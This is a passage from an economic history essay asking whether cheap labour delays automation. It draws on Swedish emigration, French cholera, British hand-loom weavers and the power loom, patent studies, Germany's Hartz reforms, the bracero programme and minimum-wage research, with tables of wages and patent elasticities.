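Emigrants might have left places that were already declining, or places with unusually enterprising people. Andersson and colleagues therefore use summer frosts between 1864 and 1867, which ruined harvests and pushed people to leave. The frosts caused more emigration where the journey to Gothenburg or Malmö, the main emigration ports, was short. Early emigrants then sent home letters and prepaid tickets, so a few bad harvests affected emigration for decades. Frosts outside the growing season, which did not damage crops, had no such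 effect.

By one estimate, 10% more emigrants led to about 6% more patents between 1867 and 1914. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.5% to 10%. The effect rises to about 9% when each patent is weighted by the number of years its owner paid to keep it in force, so the additional patents were not trivial. Agriculture, food and machinery had the largest increases.

The study cannot show that these patents saved labour, because there is no simple way to classify so many. Some clearly did, such as a device by the machine engineer Frans Thorén that let sugar mills operate with fewer workers. Farms also changed as expected. Where emigration was 10% higher, farmers had about 0.8% more draft animals per hectare and about 1.1% fewer unskilled workers per horse. Horses pulled the mowing machines and rakes of the time. County records show that farm wages rose with emigration.

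Returning emigrants could also have encouraged invention by bringing back American ideas, although Andersson and colleagues find no sign that this drove the results. In earlier work, Karadja and Prawitz found that emigration strengthened labour organisations, which could have raised pay further. That would still support a link from wages to invention, but the number of workers who left would not measure the whole rise in labour costs.

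The effect was close to zero in the 1860s and grew in each later decade. If inventors respond this slowly, a fall in pay that lasts only a few years might end before it has much effect on research.

### Cholera in France

The evidence from France is more mixed. Cholera killed about 350,000 people there in the epidemics of 1832, 1849 and 1854, before doctors understood how it spread. In *Labor scarcity, technology adoption and innovation*, Franck (2024) compares the country's 85 departments, using summer temperatures to isolate differences in deaths. Cooler northern summers were more humid, which helped the disease spread.

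Departments with more deaths used more farm machinery. Franck estimates that a department with the median death rate, 0.057% of the population, gained about 0.21 mechanised ploughs per day labourer, compared with an average of 2.8. It also produced about 4.6% more patents for agricultural hydraulics, such as irrigation equipment, over the next five years. The total number of patents did not rise.

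In industry the effect was the opposite. Mines in the worst-hit departments had fewer steam machines per worker in the following year. The difference soon disappeared in mining but lasted six to ten years in textiles. Franck concludes that machines replaced workers on farms but needed them in industry. Marczinek (2026) describes the general form of this opposing view, that firms short of workers cannot expand.

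Franck calls all these effects small, but they are large compared with the loss of labour. A death rate of 0.057% is about one person in 1,750, and Franck estimates that it raised farm wages by 0.17%. So small a change seems unlikely to have increased the number of ploughs per labourer by 7.5%. Franck suggests that people may have acted on what they expected the epidemics to do. Summer temperature may also have affected farming in ways that the statistical checks missed.

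Franck favours education as the explanation. After the epidemics, more people learned to read, and literate workers avoided badly paid farm work. Farmers then bought machines because labourers had better options, not just because some had died. AI could have the opposite effect by removing the office jobs that drew educated people away from physical work.

*The Impact of Mechanisation on Wages and Employment*, another French study, by Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf, points to high labour costs as a cause of industrial mechanisation. It finds that industries that employed many workers at high wages were more likely to later adopt steam power. This is a correlation between industries, while Franck studies a sudden shock, so both findings could be right. Owners might mechanise to reduce a large wage bill but postpone investment during an epidemic. The study also finds that industries with steam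 power later employed more people at better pay than those without it. Steam power may therefore have raised the value of an extra worker, in which case scarce labour would discourage factories from adopting it.

### Whether the effect works in reverse

These studies all examine what happens when workers become scarce, but the conjecture is about workers becoming plentiful. In Acemoglu's 2010 theory, small changes in the number of workers have symmetric effects, so if losing workers speeds up a technology, gaining them slows it down. In practice the effects may not be symmetric, because people rarely discard machines or forget inventions.

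In England, the mechanisation that scarce labour had caused was not reversed when labour became plentiful after 1815. By 1821 the army and navy had shrunk from about 350,000 men to 124,000, and the labour shortage was over. According to Voth and colleagues, threshing machines stayed in use, partly because they had become more efficient and reliable.

Older machines have sometimes disappeared, however. Chinese workers used a machine for spinning hemp in the Middle Ages but later abandoned it, and the historian Mark Elvin attributes this largely to cheap and abundant labour. The case fits the conjecture well, but it is a single example, and the machine's abandonment has several possible causes.

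The effect of a wage fall also depends on how close wages are to the level at which a machine breaks even. In Allen's calculation, a 20% cut in spinners' pay would reduce the English return on a jenny from 38% to about 27%, still far above the 15% that other investments paid. In France, the same cut would turn a return of 2.5% into a loss. The historical studies cannot show whether future robots will be closer to the English or the French case.

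Andersson and colleagues cite two recent studies that offer some direct evidence about arriving workers. Imbert and colleagues (2020) and Bustos and colleagues (2022) both found that an inflow of low-skilled labour reduced productivity and innovation. The second study is especially close to the conjecture because a new technology in one sector lowered labour costs in another. In Brazil, genetically engineered soybeans reduced the need for farm workers, who moved into manufacturing, and productivity growth in manufacturing slowed. But many of the workers joined industries that do little research, so part of the slowdown came from the growth of those industries rather than from companies cancelling projects.

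In these cases, recruiters and emigration mostly took labourers away and left many mechanics behind to build and repair machines. AI could differ because it would make labourers more plentiful but could also make engineering cheaper. When labour was short, English farmers turned to machines most where mechanics were available, so cheaper engineering could offset some of the effect of cheap labour on robotics investment.

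Local comparisons also miss part of the response. A Swedish inventor could sell a patent anywhere in the country, and when Andersson and colleagues compared types of patent, they found that patenting was three times as strongly associated with national emigration as with local emigration. Robot makers also sell abroad, so a fall in American warehouse pay would discourage them less if pay in Germany and Japan did not fall.

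## Cheap hand-loom weavers and the power loom

The British cotton industry is the closest historical parallel to the conjecture. Machines took over spinning a generation before weaving, and in between, many spinners moved to hand looms. Weavers' pay rose and then collapsed, and for decades hundreds of thousands of them competed with power looms that could do much of their work. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* compares the displaced weavers with workers AI may displace. For robotics, the spinners are a better comparison because they moved into work that machines could not yet do well.

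### From the spinning wheel to the hand loom

In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780. Larger mules cut it to 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules to 300 around 1795. Yarn became cheap and plentiful, but it was still woven by hand, so demand for weavers soared.

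William Radcliffe, a weaver's son who became a manufacturer, described the change in *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828). In 1770, preparing and spinning the yarn for one weaver took six to eight people. By 1788, nearly all his neighbours had put their spinning wheels into storage. Families with machines earned three or four times as much as before, but other families lost so much that the district as a whole gained little.

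Radcliffe called 1788 to 1803 the golden age of the trade. People put looms in barns and cart-houses, builders put up cottages with loom-shops, and families earned 40 to 120 shillings a week. As an employer of weavers, Radcliffe may have remembered their prosperity too fondly. Sydney Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) quotes an Oldham diary that says weavers of fustian, a coarse cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life in 1793. Weavers of fine cloth such as muslin earned the most, and some delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts.

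The boom resembles the early wage rise in Kording and Marinescu's model. Cheap yarn made weaving more valuable, and for a time demand grew faster than the number of weavers.

### Weavers, looms and pay

The table's employment and pay figures come from George Wood's 1910 work, as reported by Acemoglu and Johnson. The power loom counts come mostly from parliamentary reports, and the 1850 count comes from Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*. Pay is in shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling.

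| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms | Hand weavers' average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | almost none | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1829–31 | 240,000 | 55,500 | 6s 3d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 100,000 | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 250,000 | – |

In the best years of the golden age, a weaver could earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. By the 1830s, many worked six days of 14 to 16 hours, so pay per hour fell even more than the table shows. The rate for weaving one kind of cloth at Bolton fell from 29 shillings in 1797 to 5s 6d in 1834.

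Pay began to fall long before power looms were common. Chapman estimates that weavers' rates fell by 30% to 50% in the fifteen years before 1815, and thinks the power loom was not a serious competitor until 1812 at the earliest. Richard Guest, a contemporary writer quoted in William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, estimated that a boy or girl with two power looms could weave three and a half times as much as the best hand weaver. At that rate, the power looms of 1820 did the work of about 25,000 hand weavers, roughly a tenth of the total, but average pay had already fallen 59% since 1806. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute more of the fall to the power loom. The power loom could have lowered the price of plain cloth while producing only a small part of it, but the early fall in pay looks more like the result of crowding.

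Crowding probably wasn't the only cause. The number of weavers rose by 30% between 1806 and 1820, so for crowding alone to explain the fall in pay, each 1% increase in their number would have had to cut pay by about 3%, an unusually steep response. Bad harvests, heavy taxes and the disruption of war hurt the whole economy, but Chapman thinks they cannot explain why hand weavers suffered so much more than other workers.

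### Why the power loom spread slowly

Edmund Cartwright invented a power loom in the mid-1780s. In 1833, there were still twice as many hand-loom weavers as power looms.

For the first twenty years, the main obstacle to the power loom was the machine itself. Cartwright's mill at Doncaster failed, and a larger experiment in Manchester was losing money when fire destroyed it. The loom had to stop whenever its attendant dressed the warp (coated the lengthwise threads to strengthen them), so each loom needed its own weaver. In 1803 and 1804, Radcliffe and a mechanic, Thomas Johnson, patented a way to dress the warp before it went on the loom, which made it practical for one person to mind two looms. Even so, in an 1819 paper John Kennedy called it "still problematical" whether the saving in labour covered the cost of power and machinery.

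New machines also needed experienced workers. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) found that a new weaver in a nineteenth-century American cotton mill might keep a power loom running only 20% of the time. Mill owners who tried power looms with untrained staff would have seen much less output than the same machines could later produce.

Cheap labour cannot explain the early failures, because many weavers' earnings peaked in the 1790s. It better explains why hand looms survived in the 1830s, when power looms worked well. In 1839, an official investigator named Symons wrote that power looms could make many fabrics that stayed on hand looms only because of "the exceedingly low rate of wages". Cunningham adds that machines saved almost nothing on low-quality goods. Kennedy pointed out that a mill owner had to keep power looms constantly at work to make a profit. A merchant who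 employed weavers at home could give out less yarn when trade was slack. Today, Agility's Digit robot has the same disadvantage as the power loom, because it loses money if it works only one shift.

Cloths also differed in how easily a machine could weave them. In Bolton in 1834, between 7,000 and 8,000 people wove by hand and only 733 worked on power looms, which were of little use for the cloths the town made. In Oldham, hand weavers had faced competition from power looms since about 1820. Fancy goods such as Paisley shawls sold in small quantities and changed with fashion, and in 1840 some observers doubted that anyone would ever invent a machine to weave them.

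The pay of the remaining hand weavers helps to separate the effect of cheap labour from the effect of different cloths. The commissioners who investigated the trade in 1839 found that weavers whose work took both strength and skill, or unusual skill, earned 20 to 28 shillings a week. The worst-paid weavers earned 5 or 6 shillings. Cheap labour therefore explains at most the survival of hand weaving at the lower end of the trade.

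### Did high earnings prompt the invention?

Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that the weavers' golden age helped bring the power loom into use. The flood of yarn in the 1780s raised weavers' earnings, and therefore the value of the labour that a power loom would save. Inventors could then market a loom that was less efficient and cheaper to develop than the one they would have needed if earnings had stayed low. The power loom then made the weavers' skills less valuable.

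The dates support part of this argument. Cartwright had the idea for the power loom in 1784, before the golden age began, while talking with people in the spinning trade at Matlock. According to Cunningham, they worried that there would soon be too few weavers to use all the yarn. They were not complaining about high pay, although a shortage of weavers would also have raised pay. Cartwright knew nothing about textiles and lost a fortune on the loom, so he is a poor example of an inventor who compared costs and returns.

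High earnings better explain the work that followed. Other inventors improved the power loom in the 1790s, the Stockport manufacturer William Horrocks patented a better one in 1802, and Radcliffe and Johnson solved the dressing problem soon afterwards. All of them worked during the golden age or just after it. But muslin weavers earned the most, and power looms could not weave muslin well until the 1830s. In the 1790s, a loom maker could hope to replace only weavers of plainer cloth, and some, such as the fustian weavers, were already poor.

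### Did low pay delay the power loom?

A simple calculation shows how much the fall in hand weavers' pay mattered and how far better looms made up for it. Suppose a power-loom attendant earned 10 shillings a week, about the average in cotton factories in both 1806 and 1820. An early power loom needed one attendant and was hardly faster than a hand loom, so each attendant replaced about one hand weaver. With the looms Guest described in 1823, each attendant replaced about 3.5. The table shows the weekly saving in wages per attendant, before the cost of looms, power and buildings.

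| Hand weavers' pay | Early loom | Loom of 1823 |
|---|---|---|
| 20s (1806) | 10s | 60s |
| 8s 3d (1820) | −1s 9d | 18s 11d |
| 6s 3d (1830) | −3s 9d | 11s 11d |

At 1806 pay, even the early loom saved some wages. By 1820 its attendant would have cost more than the weaver the loom replaced, which supports Allen's argument that a poor machine could compete only while weavers were expensive. The fall in pay between 1806 and 1820 also removed 69% of the saving from the better loom. Even so, the better loom saved almost twice as much at 1820 pay as the early loom had at 1806 pay, so improvements to the machine more than offset the fall in wages. The true savings in later years were probably smaller, because hand weavers worked longer hours as their pay fell, and each produced more.

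The power loom spread fastest after hand-loom weavers' wages had fallen. Manchester and its surroundings had about 2,000 power looms in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, according to an 1823 account in the Modern History Sourcebook. The national total rose sevenfold between 1820 and 1833. Low pay may have delayed the power loom's takeover of the cheapest cloths by years, but did not prevent it.

Low pay might even have pushed loom makers to improve their machines, since competing with weavers who earned 6 shillings a week took a much better loom than competing with weavers who earned 20. But lower pay also reduced what a better loom was worth, and there is no direct evidence that low pay made makers work harder on improvements.

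Manufacturers had other reasons to want better looms. Power looms made more uniform cloth, which became so popular that dishonest manufacturers stamped handmade fabric "power-loom". Owners of spinning mills could add weaving sheds and sell cloth instead of yarn. The industry was also growing quickly. Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million lb in the early 1790s to 300 million lb in the early 1830s, so a loom maker could expect a large market even though each loom saved less in wages.

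Bessen's American evidence suggests that many improvements would have been worth making at almost any wage. Over the nineteenth century, the main inventions raised the efficiency of looms by about 275% and of weavers' labour by about 359%. They saved machine time almost as much as labour, which is what we would expect if Salter's objection to Hicks is right. The number of looms per weaver rose sevenfold, but the inventions' initial performance in the mills accounts for only about a doubling. Much of the remaining increase came from weavers learning to mind more looms, and mills' investment in this learning depended on wages and prices. If robotics is similar, cheap labour might slow the design of new robots less than it slows the learning that makes them productive.

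### Where the parallel is weak

Displaced spinners were only some of the people who took up hand weaving. Wool and linen weavers also switched to cotton, and Irish immigrants competed for weaving work in western Scotland. The fall in weavers' pay therefore shows that crowding can lower wages, but not how much of the crowding came from automation in spinning.

Hand weaving was also unusually easy to enter. Coarse weaving took little skill, families could do it at home, and by the early nineteenth century a newcomer could rent a loom. Many warehouse jobs are as easy to start, but skilled trades are not. Weavers found it hard to leave the trade. Factory workers earned more than hand weavers after about 1815, but the number of hand weavers stayed at about 240,000 from 1820 to 1831. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this mainly to a lack of other jobs in Lancashire, though many weavers disliked factory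 discipline. Workers in a modern city can choose from more kinds of physical work, so pay for any one kind should fall less.

No law stopped weavers' pay from falling. Weavers sought a legal minimum wage in 1808, and Cunningham notes that many mill owners would have welcomed one. John Fielden, an employer who sympathised with the weavers, proposed one again in 1835, but Parliament never agreed. Modern minimum wages limit how far crowding can push pay down. A warehouse that pays $20 an hour where the legal minimum is $15 cannot cut pay by more than 25%, which is less than half the percentage fall in weavers' pay between 1806 and 1820.

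Another difference is that AI may help engineers design robots. Spinning machines gave loom inventors no such help, and Cartwright's successors had to find each improvement by trial and error.

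## What machine makers invent when wages change

Few loom makers recorded why they worked on one improvement over another, so historians have to infer from dates whether weavers' pay influenced them. Modern patent records allow a more direct test. They describe each invention, name its owner and list the countries where the owner sought protection, so economists can count what thousands of firms invented before and after wages changed. Hémous and colleagues did this for firms around the world in a 2025 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

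### Which patents count as automation

Patent offices do not label inventions as automation, so Hémous and colleagues searched patent texts for words such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor". They counted the word "automatic" only if it appeared often, or more than once near a word such as "warehouse" or "sensor", because it also appears in patents for things like automatic transmissions.

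A single patent's wording is still a weak guide, since two applicants can describe the same machine differently. Hémous and colleagues therefore classified patents by the narrow technical categories that patent offices use, such as controls for mechanical arms. From about 268,000 applications to the European Patent Office, they calculated the share of patents in each machinery category that contained at least one of their keywords. If the share was above 48%, as it was in about one category in twenty, they counted every patent in that category as automation.

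A check of the method used data on American industries from 1980 to 1998. Industries with a larger share of automation patents among their machinery patents shifted further away from routine work and towards employing graduates, as we would expect if the machines replaced people. An alternative method by Mann and Püttmann classifies about three times as many machinery patents as automation, including many for elevators and printing machines. The stricter method suits the conjecture better because it targets machines that take over work people already do.

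### Estimating what customers pay their workers

The reward for inventing a robot depends on wages in the factories that might buy it, but no database lists the customers of thousands of machine makers. Hémous and colleagues inferred each firm's markets from where it had patented earlier. Patent protection in each country means paying for lawyers, fees and often translation, so firms seek it mainly where they expect to sell, and the average invention is protected in only two countries.

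Each country's weight for a firm is the share of the firm's machinery patents from 1971 to 1994 that had protection there, adjusted so that larger economies count for more. The weights add up to 1, and the wage that the firm's customers pay is a weighted average:

**customers' wage = sum over countries of (weight × wage in that country)**

If a country has a weight of 0.2 and wages start out the same everywhere, a 10% wage rise there raises the customers' wage by 2%. On average, a firm's largest market has a weight of 0.47 and its second largest 0.17.

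The wages are hourly labour costs in manufacturing in 41 countries. Low-skill workers are those without a high-school diploma, and high-skill workers are university graduates. Hémous and colleagues compared each year's patents from 1997 to 2011 with wages two years earlier, because research takes time to produce a patent application. They counted only inventions whose owners sought protection in at least two countries, which excludes many minor ones. The 3,236 firms in their sample produced more than half of the world's automation patents of this kind. Siemens had 1,781, while the median firm had two.

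Wages in a firm's home country can rise for reasons that also affect its research directly, such as a tax reform. The stricter comparisons therefore remove anything that affected all firms from the same country in the same year. They compare, for example, two German firms, one that sells more in Italy and one that sells more in the United States.

### How inventors responded

The table shows how patents changed when wages were 1% higher. Each range covers three versions of the calculation, which adjust for different economic conditions in the customers' countries, except in the last row, which covers all nine versions for non-automation machinery patents.

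| Patents and wages compared | Low-skill pay 1% higher | High-skill pay 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, wages in all markets | +2.7% to +3.6% | −1.6% to −2.6% |
| Automation, firms from the same country | +2.2% to +3.6% | −1.9% to −2.8% |
| Automation, foreign wages only | +4.2% to +5.3% | −2.9% to −4.5% |
| Other machinery | +0.3% to +1.7% | −1.5% to +0.3% |

Other machinery patents barely respond to wages, and only one of the nine low-skill estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, even by a lenient standard. This is strong evidence that wages matter, because the same firms made both kinds of invention, largely for the same industries, and a general boom in demand for machines should have increased both.

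Hémous and colleagues also ran the calculation 4,000 times, each time randomly giving every firm the markets of another firm from its own country, as if Siemens sold where Bosch does. Among firms from the same country, the effect of low-skill pay then averaged about zero. The real result therefore depends on where each firm sells, as it should if customers' wages are the cause.

The response peaks after two years, much faster than in nineteenth-century Sweden, where the effect of emigration on patents grew over decades. Hémous and colleagues suggest that firms may prioritize projects they have already begun. If so, a fall in wages could quickly lead firms to shelve nearly finished robots, but would take longer to affect earlier-stage research.

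These estimates come from small differences in the low-skill wages that firms' customers pay, typically only about 3% once Hémous and colleagues allow for lasting differences between firms and for trends in each industry. Nobody knows whether the same elasticity would hold if pay for physical work fell by 20% or 30%.

### If educated workers' pay falls too

Higher graduate pay reduces automation patents because it raises the cost of using machines. (One sentence in the 2024 draft calls this effect positive, but the estimates in its main table are all negative.) In the paper's model, a factory can do a job either with low-skill workers or with a machine and skilled workers. Automation is cheaper when:

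**low-skill wage ÷ low-skill productivity > (high-skill wage)^ν × (machine price)^(1 − ν)**

Here ν is the share of skilled labour in the cost of the automated method. If ν is one-third, a 10% fall in graduate pay makes automation about 3.5% cheaper. Graduate pay would have to fall by 27% to offset a 10% fall in low-skill pay.

The main estimates imply that graduate pay has a stronger effect, and that equal percentage falls in graduate and non-graduate pay would roughly cancel out. One possible reason is that engineers design and build the machines, so machine prices fall with their pay. These estimates suggest more physical automation if AI mainly lowers graduate pay.

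However, the effect of graduate pay is less certain than that of low-skill pay. When Hémous and colleagues leave out one country at a time, the low-skill effect remains clear. The graduate effect stays negative but is no longer statistically significant if any one of Germany, Japan, Britain, France or Spain is excluded. It is also not statistically significant for robot patents alone. The last column of the table shows how far graduate pay would have to fall to offset a 1% fall in low-skill pay.

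| Estimate | Low-skill elasticity | High-skill elasticity | Offsetting fall in graduate pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automation, wages in all markets | 2.7 | −2.6 | 1.0% |
| All automation, foreign wages | 5.3 | −2.9 | 1.8% |
| The same, leaving out Britain | 5.0 | −0.8 | 6.1% |
| Robots, broad definition | 7.5 | −3.1 | 2.4% |
| Robots, strict definition | 6.7 | −0.2 | 29% |

If graduate pay fell by twice the percentage that low-skill pay did, the first two rows would imply more patents and the last three fewer. There is therefore fairly good evidence that cheaper engineers would offset the effect of cheaper labourers on automation in general, but weak evidence that they would do so for robots.

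Many people with physical jobs finished high school, so they are not low-skill by this definition. When Hémous and colleagues replace low-skill wages with the wages of workers who have a diploma but no degree, they find similar elasticities, between 2.8 and 5.0. The two groups' wages move so closely together that the researchers can't reliably separate their effects.

### The Hartz reforms

Germany provides a test of the conjecture about labour becoming cheaper. Between January 2003 and January 2005, its government introduced the Hartz reforms to reduce unemployment. They loosened the rules on temporary work, subsidised the wages of people who were hard to place, lowered social contributions on low-paid jobs and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed. Labour costs for low-skilled workers stopped rising, while those for graduates kept growing.

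Hémous and colleagues studied only non-German firms, because the reforms could have affected German firms in other ways. They compared firms that had relied heavily on the German market with firms that had not. A firm with a German weight of 0.1, which is about average, had 27.1% less growth in automation patents from 2005 to 2010 than a firm with no German exposure.

The decline was specific to automation. From 2000 to 2005, the ratio of automation patents to other machinery patents rose about 5% a year at a firm with a German weight of 0.1, relative to a firm with no German exposure. From 2005 to 2010, the ratio fell about 6% a year by the same comparison.

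The measured effect is puzzlingly large, about nine times what the wage change implies for a firm that gives Germany a weight of 0.1. Hémous and colleagues say the effect fits their other estimates, because low-skill pay relative to graduate pay fell 12.3% in Germany compared with the rest of the world, which implies a 30.8% fall in patents at an elasticity of 2.5. But that calculation assumes the firm sells only in Germany. With a weight of 0.1, its customers' relative pay fell by only about 1.2%, which implies about 3% fewer patents.

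Wages may not have been the only reason, because the reforms also made it easier to find workers and to hire them temporarily, which would reduce the need for machines even if pay stayed the same. Something unrelated to the reforms may also have affected firms that sold in Germany. The test is therefore better evidence that cheaper labour discourages automation research than it is of the size of the effect.

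After 2010, firms exposed to Germany started catching up again. The reforms' effect may have been temporary, or the recession that began in 2008 may have distorted the pattern. The reforms also widened the gap between low-skill and graduate pay, whereas AI in offices might narrow it. The reforms are most like the conjecture if displaced office workers crowd into physical jobs while robot engineers remain expensive.

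### How inventions lead to further inventions

Inventors learn from one another, so a change in wages can affect firms whose own customers' wages stayed the same. Hémous and colleagues measured the automation knowledge available to each firm by adding up past patents in the countries where its inventors worked, with older patents counting for less. A 1% increase in this knowledge is associated with 0.6% to 1.4% more automation patents.

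They then simulated a world in which the skill premium was 10% lower from 1995 to 2009, so that low-skill workers were more expensive relative to graduates. The simulation works in three steps:

1. Each firm responds to the new wages. Automation patents have an elasticity of about 2.5 and other machinery patents about 0.5.
2. Each firm's own stock of past inventions changes. This slightly weakens the response, because firms that have already patented a lot of automation tend to patent a little less of it afterwards.
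3. The extra patents add to the knowledge that other firms can use, so those firms invent more too.

On average over 800 runs, automation's share of machinery patents was 4.3 percentage points higher. The direct response to wages accounted for only 2.0 points. The actual share rose by 4.4 points over the period.

If physical workers became cheaper relative to graduates, the same process would run in reverse. Fewer robots would be invented, which would leave other inventors with less to build on. But the simulation holds the skill premium fixed. In reality, more automation would tend to raise the premium again, which would discourage further automation. Hémous and colleagues warn against reading the result as a forecast.

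### When workers arrive

West Germany experienced something like crowding in the 1990s. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans arrived from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006. At first they could settle where they liked, and many chose places with factory jobs. From 1996, most West German states assigned them to districts by quotas set without regard to the local job market. Those who moved away within three years lost their welfare benefits.

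Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024), in *Labor supply and automation innovation*, used these assignments to compare 127 regions. Where the arrivals increased the low-skilled workforce by 10%, automation's share of patents fell by about 3.3 percentage points, which is about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The number of other patents barely changed.

Some of the immigrants resembled displaced office workers. Alexander Danzer explains in an account by his university, KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt, that German employers did not recognise these immigrants' Soviet qualifications, so they had to take manual jobs. Many companies then found it better to hire them than to research labour-saving machines.

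The effect came mainly from large manufacturers improving their own production processes. Hémous and colleagues studied a different route, in which machine makers respond to their customers' wages. Extra workers in one German region would hardly affect a robot maker that sells worldwide, but they would affect a car factory there that designs some of its own equipment. Local studies can therefore miss much of the effect on companies that sell robots.

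Danzer and colleagues also found that automation patents fell because firms employed more people, not because wages fell. German labour rules keep wages from adjusting quickly. An employer who can easily fill vacancies has less need for a robot, even if pay stays the same. If AI made vacancies easier to fill, robotics research could slow before warehouse pay fell.

The decline occurred only in regions where employers had been short of workers. Further arrivals made no clear difference where many people were already looking for jobs. If AI displaced many office workers, the first to look for physical jobs might therefore affect research more than those who followed. The effect peaked in the fourth year after the government began assigning immigrants and then faded.

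Other studies of cheap labour give mixed results. Doran and Yoon, cited by Danzer and colleagues, found that low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century increased the overall rate of invention. This need not contradict the German result, since immigration can increase the number of inventions while reducing the share that saves labour. Bena and Simintzi, cited by Hémous and colleagues, studied American firms with good access to Chinese workers. They found that after a 1999 trade agreement between the two countries, these firms devoted a smaller share of their inventions to improving production processes. Such improvements include some automation but also ways to save materials.

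### When farm workers leave

The opposite happened in the United States in 1964, when it ended the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to American farms since 1942. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) measures each crop's dependence on these workers by the foreign share of its seasonal labour, which ranged from 55% for lettuce to 2% for tobacco.

San searched patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the first crop it mentioned. This gave 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985. After the programme ended, a crop with a foreign share one percentage point higher had 3.3% more patents a year. A typical difference of 16 points meant about 70% more patents, or nearly three extra a year.

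Crops that depended on Mexican workers could have become easier to mechanise for unrelated reasons. San therefore also predicted each crop's dependence from how close its farms were to Mexico and how many people of Mexican origin lived nearby in 1940. The estimated effects on patents were mostly somewhat higher with predicted dependence than with actual dependence. Before 1965, patents for the more dependent crops had not been growing faster than patents for other crops.

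The response was also larger for tasks that required more labour. A one-point higher foreign share led to 3.1% more patents for harvesting, which took about half of the working hours, and 0.9% more for cultivating, which took about a quarter. For working the soil, which took about 15%, the estimate was slightly below zero. We would expect this if scarce labour encourages labour-saving inventions more than others.

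The number of patents rose immediately, so some inventions were probably almost ready when the workers left. But it stayed high for at least 15 years, while the effect in the German regions was temporary. This may be because the bracero programme never returned, whereas fewer ethnic Germans arrived over time. Another possible explanation is that the farm study follows crops rather than places. Inventors across the country could build on a better tomato harvester, but a German region that fell behind could still use ideas from elsewhere.

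San quotes an earlier study by Runsten and LeVeen, who wrote that cheap Mexican labour had "allowed the mechanization of these specialty crops to be postponed". This closely matches the conjecture about robots, although San measured what happened when labour became scarce rather than when it was plentiful. San also applies the result to AI, arguing that workers displaced by AI increase the supply of labour, which discourages further AI development. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo's self-correcting loop, this argument does not explain why cheap labour would slow robots more than software.

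Farm wages did not rise much after the Mexican workers left. San cites work by Clemens and colleagues, who found no effect on the pay or employment of American farm workers. San suggests that new machines may have held wages down. As in Germany, inventors seem to have responded to how many workers employers could find, even though pay showed little visible change. Land values fell in the counties that had depended most on the programme, which indicates that the new machines did not fully compensate farmers for the loss of workers.

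### Minimum wages

A minimum wage changes the price of labour directly. Hémous and colleagues repeat their analysis using the minimum wage instead of low-skill pay, with data from 22 countries. A 1% increase in the minimum wage is associated with 1.4% to 2.6% more automation patents, though one of the nine estimates is not statistically significant. The effect is probably smaller than that of low-skill pay partly because most factory workers earn more than the minimum.

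In a summary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Amrita Nain and Yan Wang describe their study of US minimum wage increases between 1987 and 2017. They counted patents containing words such as "automatic" or "robot" in the two years before and after each increase. Larger increases led to more automation patents by firms based in the affected state, but not to more patents of other kinds.

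A strong economy may lead a state to raise its minimum wage and could also encourage research. Nain and Wang therefore compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Automation patents increased only on the side where the minimum wage had risen. Federally imposed increases, which depend less on local conditions, had a similar effect.

The increase came mainly from small firms in manufacturing and in the information sector. Small firms are more likely to operate and sell locally, so a change in one state affects them more. The information firms might develop software for employers of low-paid workers, in which case pay for physical work could influence some software research as well as research on machines.

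### What patents leave out

A patent is a step between research spending and a working machine. Many patents never become products, and companies keep some inventions secret. A fall in patents could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall in research, and it does not directly measure how much longer it will take before robots can do a particular job.

Some patents are also much more important than others. When Hémous and colleagues give more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, their results hardly change, as long as they cap the weight of the most cited ones. Without the cap, the effect of low-skill pay is no longer statistically clear in two of the nine versions. The researchers suggest that luck largely determines which projects produce outstanding inventions. Wages might therefore predict the number of improvements to existing robots better than they predict when a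 breakthrough will come.

The machinery in these studies also predates modern AI. Factory robots between 1997 and 2011 mostly repeated movements that engineers had programmed, while many robots now in development learn from data. Research on learning robots could respond more to wages, because these robots could replace workers in a wider range of physical jobs, or less, because investors hope to use them for tasks that no worker could do.

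Hémous and colleagues compare firms in the same industry and year, so their estimates exclude anything that helps all of those firms equally. If AI made robotics research cheaper everywhere, the number of robot patents could rise even as low wages held back innovation at the firms whose customers paid their workers the least.

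## What employers install when wages change

Economists study employers' purchases through customs records, factory surveys and harvest statistics, since patents show only what inventors hope to sell. Purchases matter to the conjecture because sales of existing robots help pay for research on later ones.

### Robot imports on either side of a state border

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026). The paper links import records to confidential census data on about 240,000 single-plant manufacturing firms from 1992 to 2021 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs*). A firm counts as having adopted robots once it starts importing them from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

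Like Nain and Wang in their study of patents, the researchers compare firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Among these firms, a 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by 8.4%, close to the 8% in their broader estimates. The result holds after adjusting for each firm's size, age and industry.

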